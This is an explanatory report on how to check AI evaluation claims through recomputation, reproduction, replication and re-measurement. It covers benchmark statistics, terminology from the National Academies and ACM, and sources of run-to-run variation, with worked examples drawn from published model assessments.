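# Reproduction, Replication and Re-measurement as Checks on AI Evaluation Claims

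## What an evaluation claim says and why it needs checking

An evaluation of an AI model is a test, or a set of tests, of what the model can do or how it behaves. Developers publish results when they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups also publish their own. An evaluation claim is a statement about a model based on such results. It may be a single score, such as the share of exam questions the model answered correctly, or a judgement inferred from results in several steps, such as that the model could not help someone build a new kind of weapon. Other people can check a claim by running the same test again on the same version of the model (reproduction), by testing the same claim with new evidence (replication), or by measuring again after the model has changed (re-measurement). How much these checks can establish depends on what the claim is based on.

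### One score and its parts

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a score of 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA Diamond for GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice biology, chemistry and physics questions written by PhD-level experts. The details in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show that the score depends on many things besides the model, though it is easy to read as a property of the model alone.

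CAISI tested a snapshot, meaning one fixed version of a model. Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so CAISI could download them and run the model on its own servers. It chose a version that stores the weights at reduced precision because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. CAISI did not test Z.ai's online service and warns that results there may differ. A product name can cover several versions. OpenAI explains in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, that the older GPT-5.6 Sol has one version for programmers and a slightly different one for chat in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, mentions several snapshots from training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic therefore specifies that its results come from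 the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it indicates otherwise.

The harness is everything used to administer and score the test: the items, the prompts around them, any tools the model may use, the settings, the code and the scorer. People who use the same GPQA Diamond items often use different harnesses. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay from a research organisation that runs many tests of this kind, compares four software libraries and finds four different prompts for the same items. The default temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on a test with only 198 items.

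Scores on other tests depend more on the harness. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10% lower. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software, changing the software that gives the model its tools shifts the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A claim also rests on some number of runs, where a run is one pass of the harness over the model. CAISI's 91.4 is consistent with a single run with 181 right answers out of 198. Its score of 98.6 for the same model on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems, must be an average of several runs, because scores from a single run can only change in steps of 3.3 points. How an evaluator picks among results also matters. OpenAI lists 96.0% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-6 Astra and explains that its scores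 are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. The highest of several noisy results tends to be somewhat higher than what the same setting would score on a second try, so it is a different quantity from the score at one setting chosen beforehand.

The test date is also part of the claim. It matters little for weights stored on CAISI's own disk, but a company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a score from June may describe a model that users can no longer access in September.

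### From saved outputs to a score

An evaluation run produces a file of outputs. A scorer marks each one right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. For multiple-choice questions, the scorer is usually a few lines of code that search the text for a letter. The score is accurate only if the code recognises a right answer when the model gives one. Epoch AI's benchmarking site gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% there on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, although blind guessing would score 25%. The low figure reflects the model's formatting more than its knowledge of science. A second team using the same harness would get about 15% again, so someone has to read the outputs to find the fault.

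When answers are free text, evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade them. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to compare these grades with human grades on a representative sample. It also advises them to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings.

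Even with a perfect scorer, the score would vary from run to run because the same model gives different answers to the same question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different final answer. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but outputs still vary somewhat for reasons such as how the provider groups requests into batches. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing test results, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

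The usual measure of this noise is the standard error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its observed accuracy p is then 0.8, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 72% to 88%. If many people each drew a fresh sample of 100 questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error.

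For GLM-5.2 the formula gives √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198), or 2.0 points, so CAISI's "± 2.0" is one standard error and the 95% interval runs from about 87.5% to 95.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 90.9% in the same table, equivalent to one fewer correct answer. That difference is too small to show that GLM-5.2 knows more science.

The formula breaks down when a model scores 100%. CAISI lists GPT-5.5 at 100.0 ± 0.0 on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. But a model that can solve 95% of such problems would still get a perfect score on about one in five sets of 30.

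The interval also covers only chance variation. A bad prompt or a faulty scorer shifts every run in the same direction without increasing the standard error. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55 ± 3% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap, but it could not trace the cause because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature. Gaps this large seem uncommon on this test. Epoch AI later compared the reported scores of eight leading models with its own measurements and found no significant differences. However, its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points.

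### The questions on the test and the questions they stand for

Evaluators do not always specify which quantity a standard error measures uncertainty about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

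Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy usually have nearly the same estimate, the plain average of the results, but their uncertainty differs. The estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model can answer the same question differently from run to run, and an evaluator can make that uncertainty as small as desired with more runs. The estimate of generalized accuracy has additional uncertainty from which questions the test happened to include, which only more questions can reduce.

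The arithmetic is short. Let W be the average variance of the model's results within a question, B the variance of its success rate between questions, n the number of questions and m the number of runs. The squared standard error is then

- W / (m × n) for benchmark accuracy,
- (B + W/m) / n for generalized accuracy.

With right-or-wrong scoring, B + W equals p(1 − p), so for a single run the second line is the familiar formula. Two models could both score 91.4% on 198 questions. One always answers the same 181 correctly and misses the other 17. Its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, but the standard error of its generalized accuracy stays at 2.0 points no matter how many times it is run. The other model has a 91.4% chance of answering each question correctly, and ten runs reduce both of its standard errors to 0.6 points.

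Real models lie between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but scored much higher on some questions than on others. On a task about the validity of logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less from question to question.

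Confusing the two quantities leads to false precision. An analyst who asks 198 questions ten times each and enters n = 1,980 into the formula gets 0.6 points, even for the model whose true figure is 2.0. *evalci* cites a 2024 methods note by Miller, which says that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated questions. The opposite error is also possible. NIST points out that the plain formula gives intervals that are too wide for anyone who only wants benchmark accuracy. A difference between two models can be significant on the 198 questions but not on the wider set.

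Keller and colleagues propose a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

### From a score to a capability

Generalized accuracy still concerns questions like those in the benchmark. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the wider set consists of questions that would pass the same filter. Claiming that a model "can do graduate-level science" requires a further argument about what the test measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term "measurement construct" for the ability that an evaluator means to measure,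 and its example is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That ability is much narrower than doing science, which includes choosing a problem and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

There is some evidence on how well a GPQA Diamond score predicts performance on other tests. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology with short written answers, CAISI measured 74.5 ± 3.1 for GLM-5.2, far below its 91.4 on GPQA Diamond. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, though the two are level on GPQA Diamond. The label "graduate-level" also describes difficulty for people, and NIST's analysis found that the difficulty question writers had assigned to GPQA Diamond items was only weakly related to how hard the items were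 for models.

Anyone who infers a capability from a score must also assume that the model worked out the answers rather than recalled them. Epoch AI cautions that models may have seen the same or similar questions in training, which would inflate their scores. Testing the model on new questions can reveal this inflation, but rerunning the same test cannot, because memorized answers would raise the score both times.

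### From a capability to a risk judgement

Developers also use test results to decide whether a model is dangerous. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asks whether the model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which means it could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. On the relevant automated tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger in this area and that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold. Reproducing all the automated scores would therefore confirm only part of the basis for that decision.

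The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold. It treats Opus 5 as if it did, applies safeguards such as classifiers that screen requests, and calls the remaining risk low but not negligible. That claim about risk includes assumptions about attackers, what currently holds them back and how well the safeguards work. Good results on a safety test are also limited evidence. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

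### Why an international assessment must know which check took place

An international scientific assessment, in which experts from many countries summarise the evidence for governments, relies mostly on tests that other people ran. The experts cannot assume that every "independently checked" result has had the same kind of check. In April 2026, for example, CAISI (2026) reproduced the GPQA Diamond result that DeepSeek had reported for its Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ruled out errors in CAISI's setup of the model. DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks put the model level with US models about two months old. CAISI's own suite, which was fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Citing the reproduced score as support for the two-month figure would have misled readers, even though the score was correct. The experts also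 cannot assume that evaluators all work and report in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". For each result they use, the experts have to find out whether someone repeated the test, tried the claim on different questions, or measured a newer version of the model.

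## The National Academies and ACM definitions, adapted to AI models

Researchers had names for these checks long before language models existed, but different fields use the same names for different checks. Two sets of definitions are especially relevant to AI. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives definitions for all disciplines. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The two sets use different names for a second run of the same test on the same model, and neither has a term for measuring a model again after it has changed.

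### The National Academies' four questions

The committee behind the 2019 report started from four questions that people can ask about any scientific result:

- Are the data and the analysis clear and open enough for someone else to check the result?
- When someone does check, do the data and the analysis support it?
- Does the result appear again when researchers repeat the study in the same setting?
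- Does it also appear in a wider range of settings?

All four apply to CAISI's score of 91.4 for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond. Readers can ask whether they have access to the prompts, settings and saved answers, whether counting the correct answers gives 91.4, whether GLM-5.2 would score about the same in a second test, and whether it would do as well on other science questions.

The committee distinguishes reproducibility from replicability by whether someone gathers new data. Reproducibility is "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", with the same code and methods and under the same conditions of analysis. The second researcher only recalculates the published result. The committee expects identical numbers in most cases but accepts small differences in some settings, such as when a computer splits a calculation among many processors and rounding errors vary. A match does not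 prove that the result is correct because, as the National Academies point out, an undetected mistake in the code can give the same wrong number twice.

Replicability is "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study gathers its own data. The same team or a new one may do the work, following the original method closely or using a different one. The committee expects less agreement between such studies than between two calculations. Even a rigorous study may fail to replicate, and a single failure does not refute the original claim. Generalizability, the committee's third term, is the extent to which a result holds in other contexts or populations.

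### Opposite uses of the same words

The committee had to choose its own definitions because no usage was common to all fields. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted dozens of publications into three groups:

- Group A makes no distinction between "reproduce" and "replicate". A 1995 article by the political scientist Gary King, for example, uses "replication" for everything.
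- Group B1 uses "reproduce" for getting the result again from the original data and code, and "replicate" for reaching the same finding with new data.
- Group B2 uses the two words the other way round.

Pattern B1, which Barba considers predominant, began with the geophysicist Jon Claerbout. From about 1990 he required his doctoral students at Stanford to leave their work so that colleagues could rebuild its figures with a single command. His group analysed unique recordings of seismic waves, so it was not concerned with repeating studies on new data. In 2006 Peng and colleagues, writing about epidemiology, added "replication" for studies by independent investigators with independent data. Barba traces pattern B2 to a 2009 workshop paper on machine learning, in which Drummond swapped the meanings of the two terms with little justification. ACM adopted B2 in 2016, so computer scientists who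 followed it used both terms in the opposite sense to researchers who followed B1.

The National Academies chose definitions that match B1, and ACM did the same a year later, after the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, recommended that it align its terms with those of other sciences. ACM swapped the two terms and left the definitions unchanged.

### ACM's definitions since 2020

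ACM awards badges to papers when other people have checked their results or materials. Its definitions depend on who does the work and whose artifacts they use. An artifact is a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, scripts, input data or raw results. Repeatability, in the short form given in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Version 1.1, the current version, defines the other two terms as follows for computational experiments:

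- Reproducibility (different team, same experimental setup): an independent group gets the same result with "the author's own artifacts".
- Replicability (different team, different experimental setup): the independent group gets the same result "using artifacts which they develop completely independently".

Badges that ACM issued until 14 May 2020 follow version 1.0. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore describes what ACM now calls a reproduction. ACM promised to add the badge history to its online citation pages but not to change the original documents, so offline readers of old papers may still see the earlier term.

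The archived page for version 1.0 is no longer a reliable source for the old meaning either. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the entry for reproducibility pairs the new definition, which uses the author's artifacts, with the old label "different experimental setup". Further down the page, the "Results Reproduced" badge still requires a result obtained without the author's artifacts. Anyone who cites ACM should quote version 1.1 and give the version number.

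### Metrology and the unchanged object

ACM took its approach from metrology, the science of measurement, because the result of a computing experiment is like a measurement of a "virtual object". The standard vocabulary of metrology comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its *repeatability condition of measurement* covers repeated measurements by the same people with the same procedure and equipment, in one place and over a short time. For reproducibility, JCGM allows the place, people and equipment to differ, and says a specification should list which conditions changed and which did not. In both cases the result is a degree of agreement, such as a standard deviation, rather than a pass or fail.

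Barba objects that ACM made a leap in deriving its definitions from the vocabulary. The vocabulary has no entry for "replicability", and its idea of reproducibility applies about equally well whether a second researcher uses the original code or new code. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also finds that ACM's definitions do not quite match their source. It avoids the problem by using the terms "reproducibility under same conditions" and "reproducibility under varied conditions".

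Metrologists assume in all of these definitions that they are measuring "the same or similar objects", even over a long period. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from a French university, describes an intermediate condition in which operators, calibrations and equipment may change over time, but the objects must still be the same or similar. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which national standards bodies voted between April and July 2026, keeps all three sets of conditions.

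The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. According to JCGM's *measurand*, specifying it requires describing the state of the object, so a change in the object can change the measurand. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) gives an example from the British Museum. Two records put the weight of a torc fragment, part of an ancient neck ring, at 92 g. In 1991 conservators removed dirt and corrosion from it, and five later weighings gave between 87.2 and 88.1 g. The standard deviation is about 0.4 g for those five but about 2.2 g for all seven. The larger figure mostly reflects the cleaning, so it is a poor measure of how consistently museum staff can weigh a torc.

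Belz lists the treatment of the object as a condition that can vary, alongside the scales and the staff. This works for recording the facts, but a single measure of agreement across all seven weighings counts the loss of 4 g of dirt as measurement error. The same problem occurs when an AI score rises because a company has improved its model.

### Where the definitions come apart for AI

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so an independent team that reruns an evaluation gets a new set of answers. Under the National Academies' wording, these answers are new data, so the rerun is a replication even if the questions, code and model are the same. Under ACM's wording, the rerun is a reproduction because the independent team used the original team's artifacts and procedure.

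The stricter reading of the National Academies' definition, in which a reproduction starts from the model's saved answers, seems more faithful to the report. The report recommends saving the outputs of steps that are nondeterministic and impossible to reproduce in principle, which suggests that a second researcher would start from those outputs. Another reading would count the benchmark questions as the "input data" and the model as part of the code, so that a rerun would be a reproduction within an accepted range of variation. But the report's examples of such variation are rounding differences and cosmic rays that disturb a supercomputer, and in those cases every output approximates one correct value. A language model that solves a problem in half of its attempts has no single correct output for the runs to approximate.

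The two bodies disagree because the National Academies call a check a replication when someone gathers new data, while ACM does so only when someone builds new artifacts. Both would call a recount of saved answers a reproduction and a test with new questions and new code a replication. They disagree only about a rerun, which produces new data with old artifacts.

Either set of terms can therefore mislead a reader of AI evaluations. A second team can "reproduce" a result in ACM's sense by only recounting the saved answers, without testing whether the original run was lucky. Running the same questions again can be enough to "replicate" a result in the National Academies' sense, but it cannot reveal that the model had memorized them.

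Neither the National Academies nor ACM has a category for an object that changes between measurements. The nearest case in the National Academies' report is a large economic database to which new data are continuously added. The same query later returns different data, so another researcher can replicate the study but cannot reproduce it. The comparison with a hosted AI model is limited because a company's update to the model changes the subject of the claim itself, while additions to the database change only the evidence about an economy. A question about wages in 2010 stays the same as the database grows.

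If a claim covers a whole product line, for example that every version of a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request, evaluators could treat the new version as another "population" and call the test a check of generalizability. More often, they want to know what the current version can do. If the old version scored 70% and the new one scores 80%, both scores can be right.

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They adopt ACM's version 1.1 definitions but report that their work fits neither "reproducibility" nor "replicability", because models change and the original materials were imperfect. They therefore use the two terms interchangeably unless they specify otherwise.

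This choice is reasonable because they wanted to know whether the published materials would give the published results. None of the five studies that the team could run gave those results in full. The team also had no sure way to sort its attempts into categories. OpenAI promises that a "pinned" model, which users request by a dated version name, will stay stable, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how far this holds in practice.

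When a second result differs from the first, the original score may have been a lucky run, the instructions may have left something out, or the model may have changed. If one word covers every kind of attempt, readers cannot tell which of these explanations the second attempt could rule out. For AI evaluation, it is better to list what the second team kept the same and to write "unknown" where it could not find out.

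### The adapted scheme

The scheme below keeps the two existing distinctions, whether the data are new and whether the methods are new, and adds a third, whether the model has changed. It follows metrology in treating the model snapshot as the object being measured and the harness as the measuring system. This also solves a problem with ACM's definition of replicability, which calls for entirely independent artifacts. A model is itself a digital artifact created by its developer, so on a literal reading nobody outside the company could meet that requirement when testing it. Because the scheme treats the model as the object being measured, it requires only the harness to be new.

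| Check | Saved outputs | Harness | Snapshot | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Same | Same scoring and analysis | Same, not run again | Same |
| Re-analysis | Same | Different scoring or analysis | Same, not run again | Same |
| Reproduction | New | Same | Same | Same |
| Replication | New | New items or methods | Same | Same |
| Re-measurement | New | Same where possible | Changed | New: the model's present state, or the size of the change |

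Recomputation is what the National Academies call reproducibility. For GLM-5.2, it would mean applying CAISI's scorer to the saved answers again and getting 91.4. Re-analysis uses the same answers but a different defensible method. Recomputing Epoch AI's score for Yi-34B-Chat would give 15% again, but a re-analysis that accepted correct answers in the wrong format would probably raise it.

Reproduction here has ACM's current meaning, except that the model has to generate new answers. Another laboratory could reproduce CAISI's result by downloading the same weights and running the same harness. To replicate it, the laboratory would test those weights with newly written science questions or another method. If Z.ai released an update to GLM-5.2, testing the update would be a re-measurement.

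The adapted definitions do not depend on who does the work, so a developer can reproduce or replicate its own result. The National Academies also allow the original investigators to replicate their own study, whereas ACM would call a developer's rerun of its own test repeatability. A report should always disclose who did the work, because a second team may notice an error that the first would repeat and has less reason to hope for a particular answer.

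The possible checks also depend on how broad the claim is. "GLM-5.2 scores 91.4% on GPQA Diamond" refers to one set of questions, so a test with other questions cannot replicate it. "GLM-5.2 can answer graduate-level science questions" is broader, so new questions can test it directly. Generalizability depends on the claim's breadth too. A test in French is a replication if the original claim covers French, and otherwise it tests a new claim.

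Deciding whether two harnesses are the same takes care. Belz complains that most definitions in the field do not explain how to do this, and describes several attempts to repeat a test of a program that grades essays by language learners. The original score was 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher, Bestgen, ran the original code and got 0.680 on a Mac but 0.722 in a container, a package that supplies a fixed software environment. Another team rewrote the program in a different programming language and got 0.732, which is closer to the original score than Bestgen's Mac result. The software environment should therefore be among the things kept the same.

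If a team changes the harness and the snapshot together, it cannot tell which change caused a difference in the score. To separate the two, it needs a bridging run, which tests the old snapshot with the revised harness. Without one, the result is a new evaluation and not a check on the old claim.

### Hard cases

Suppose a laboratory makes its software fully deterministic, so that the same snapshot always gives the same answers and a rerun produces a file identical to the saved one. Under the National Academies' definitions, that one technical setting would arguably turn the rerun from a replication into a reproduction. In the adapted scheme it is a reproduction either way, because the team has run the snapshot again. It also still differs from a recomputation, because it confirms that the stated prompts, settings and weights produce the saved answers. Determinism reduces the tolerance to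 zero, where the tolerance is the largest difference, fixed in advance, at which two results count as agreeing. But a perfect match does not show how much the score would vary if a few words of the prompt were different.

A provider may withdraw a judge model between the original test and the check. The judge is part of the harness. If a new judge grades the saved answers, the check is a re-analysis. If the new judge grades new answers from the tested model, the check is a replication, though a narrow one, since the questions are the same and only the scoring method is new. A difference in the score could then come from the answers or from the judge. To separate the two, the team can have the new judge grade the old answers as well and compare its grades for the old and new answers.

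Even an unchanged judge can grade the same answer differently the second time. An exact recomputation therefore requires the judge's original grades as well as the answers it graded. The National Academies advise researchers to save intermediate results of this kind. A provider may also update the judge without changing its name, and a team trying to reproduce the result would then unknowingly use a different measuring system.

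A company can also change the tested model without changing its name, even in the middle of a test. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 questions to a hosted chatbot and the company replaces the model after the first 100. The old version answers 70% of its questions correctly and the new one 80%, so the published score is 75%, which nobody could expect to reproduce with either version. If the logs show which version gave each answer, the evaluator can report two scores, each with a wider margin of error because it rests on half the questions. If the questions were not in random order, one version may also have received easier ones. Without version records, the score supports only a claim about the service on the days of the test.

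Agent tests on the live internet are hard to reproduce because the web pages and search results are part of the harness, and evaluators cannot hold them fixed. Between two runs, a website may close or somebody may post the solution to a task, so a rerun with the same model snapshot is not a strict reproduction. Evaluators can instead save copies of the pages and let the agent use only those. Others can then reproduce the test, but the claim is narrower, because an agent that copes with saved pages may fail on live sites that block it or change their layout. Alternatively, evaluators can make a claim about the live web over a stated period. The state of the web on any one day is then a sample from that period, and a run the following week is a replication under new conditions. To test whether an update improved the agent, evaluators can run the old and new model snapshots on the same days,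 so that changes in the web affect both.

### A worked example

The name of a check also determines how large a difference between results is acceptable. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and one model snapshot always solves 120 of them, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the remaining 40. Its mean score is (120 + 20) / 200, or 70%.

In a run on these 200 items, chance affects only the 40 that the model solves half the time. A result of this kind has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average variance within an item is

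W = (40 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.05.

The variance of the success rates between items is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

B = (120 × 1² + 40 × 0.5² + 40 × 0²) / 200 − 0.7² = 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16.

In a reproduction, both teams use the same items, so only W counts. The standard error of one run is √(0.05 / 200), or 1.6 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the range for 95% of cases:

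1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 4.4 points.

In a replication with new questions, each team has its own sample from a large pool of such items, so B counts as well:

1.96 × √(2 × (0.05 + 0.16) / 200) ≈ 9.0 points.

Suppose the original team reports 73% and a second team gets 67%. If the second team ran the same items, chance would produce a gap of at least 6 points only about once in 100 attempts, so the two teams should look for a difference in their prompts, code, settings or snapshots. If the second team used a fresh sample of items, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in five attempts, so the results count as consistent. The National Academies likewise treat the distance between two averages and the likelihood that chance explains it as separate considerations when comparing measurements.

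Using the wrong tolerance leads to errors in both directions. A team that allowed 9 points in a reproduction would miss a harness fault that shifted the score by 6. A team that allowed only 4.4 points in a replication would reject about a third of sound results. Belz recommends first measuring the variation under identical conditions, since only variation beyond that baseline can be due to a change in conditions. In this example, a team would need repeated runs on the same items to learn that 40 of them are unstable, because a single run shows 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones but not which would change on another run.

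If both teams run every item ten times and average the results, the tolerance falls from 4.4 to 1.4 points for a reproduction, but only from 9.0 to 8.0 for a replication. If the software were deterministic, the tolerance would be zero for a reproduction and would stay at 9.0 for a replication with single runs.

The wide tolerance also means that agreement in a replication of this size is weak evidence. If the model had memorized some of the original items, and its true score on the original set was 6 points higher than on new items, a comparison of two single runs with 200 items each would miss the difference about three times out of four.

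The same 6-point gap would mean something different in the other checks. In a recomputation with a deterministic scorer, any gap shows that somebody made a mistake or used a different file. In a re-measurement, a fall from 73% to 67% on the same items would estimate how much the model had changed. If the new snapshot's answers varied about as much from run to run as the old one's, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall, and both scores could still be correct.

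## Reproduction: running the same test again on the same model version

A reproduction tests whether the stated harness gives about the same result when run again on the stated snapshot. The team first recomputes the original score from the saved outputs, then fixes the snapshot and settings, reruns the test and compares the two results within a tolerance. Recomputing comes first because a team that starts with the new run and gets a different score cannot tell whether the model answered differently or the first team miscounted.

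### Recomputing the score from saved outputs

For a recomputation, the second team needs the model's outputs, their grades, the scorer and the analysis code. It applies the code to the files and checks that the result matches the published figure. This takes little compute because nobody has to run the model, and it catches ordinary mistakes such as miscounts, lost files and swapped labels.

Two accounts of the same tests disagree, apparently because one of them swapped the model labels. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran two language models, Model E and Model F, on hacking tasks at several temperatures. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, that Model E succeeded less often at higher temperatures and that Model F hardly changed. In its web summary, *International joint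 testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes that Model F declined. Anyone with the saved scores could check which account is right by counting each model's successes at each temperature.

Saved outputs also allow a re-analysis without new runs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes each ran the same 12 office tasks with the same three agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The Singaporean team left out runs that hit a step limit. On the six tasks that Korea had designed, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 20 of the Singaporean team's 55 finished runs, or 36.4%. If the five unfinished runs count as failures, the figure is 20 of 60, or 33.3%. The Korean team, whose 60 runs all finished, got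 31.7%. The rule about unfinished runs accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the institutes' results.

### Fixing the snapshot and the settings

Before the new run, the team has to obtain the same snapshot and restore every setting. If the weights can be downloaded, the team can compare hashes to check that the files match. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the model is hosted, the team can only request a dated version name and save the name that the provider returns with each answer.

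Papers report temperature more often than any other setting, but it does not fully determine how the software chooses tokens. In the tests by Seah and colleagues, the software could choose among all possible tokens for Model E. For Model F, it considered only the 64 most likely tokens (a setting called top-k), then narrowed those to the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability (top-p). Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits may have made Model F less sensitive to temperature. Two teams could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still draw from different sets of tokens.

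Providers also do not always apply the settings a user requests. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found four cases in which a provider's service contradicted its documentation. In one, a model wrote 39 times as many tokens as the limit allowed. Another provider refused requests at temperature zero and accepted only 0.6. A team should therefore send a few trial requests and check the answers before relying on a setting.

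### Why identical requests get different answers

The random choice of tokens is usually the largest source of variation. Seah and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at each of the 79 hacking tasks in the Intercode benchmark, at a temperature of 0.7. On 49% of the tasks, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Model F did so on 57%. With a single attempt per task, chance would have decided the result on about half the benchmark. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

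Some software accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. A seed helps when the team runs the model on its own computers, but a provider may ignore the seed or reject a request that includes one.

Shared servers add variation even at temperature zero. A provider's software processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums, according to LMSYS's post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, such rounding differences shift the token probabilities slightly. When two tokens are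 almost equally likely, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published an analysis of this effect in September 2025. In passages quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the company argues that outputs vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. It rejects a common explanation, that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a language model seldom involves such additions. Its solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that perform each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. With them, the company got identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

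A provider can also change its hardware or software while the weights and the model's name stay the same. Zhu and Zhang cite a warning in Anthropic's documentation that such changes can cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

The judge is also a language model, so its grades vary for the same reasons. In the Singaporean and Korean test, a fourth model both played the human user and graded the results. The agent, the simulated user and the judge could each act differently in a second run. A team can measure how much of the variation comes from the judge by having it grade the same saved outputs twice, since only the judge can make those grades differ.

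### Zhu and Zhang's stability tests

Zhu and Zhang wanted to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They preregistered thresholds for how consistent its judgements had to be and allowed no later changes. The model missed the thresholds in both of their campaigns, so they never ran the planned study. Their logs contain 52,988 attempted requests, but they stress that this is the volume of the audit, and the results rest on much smaller samples.

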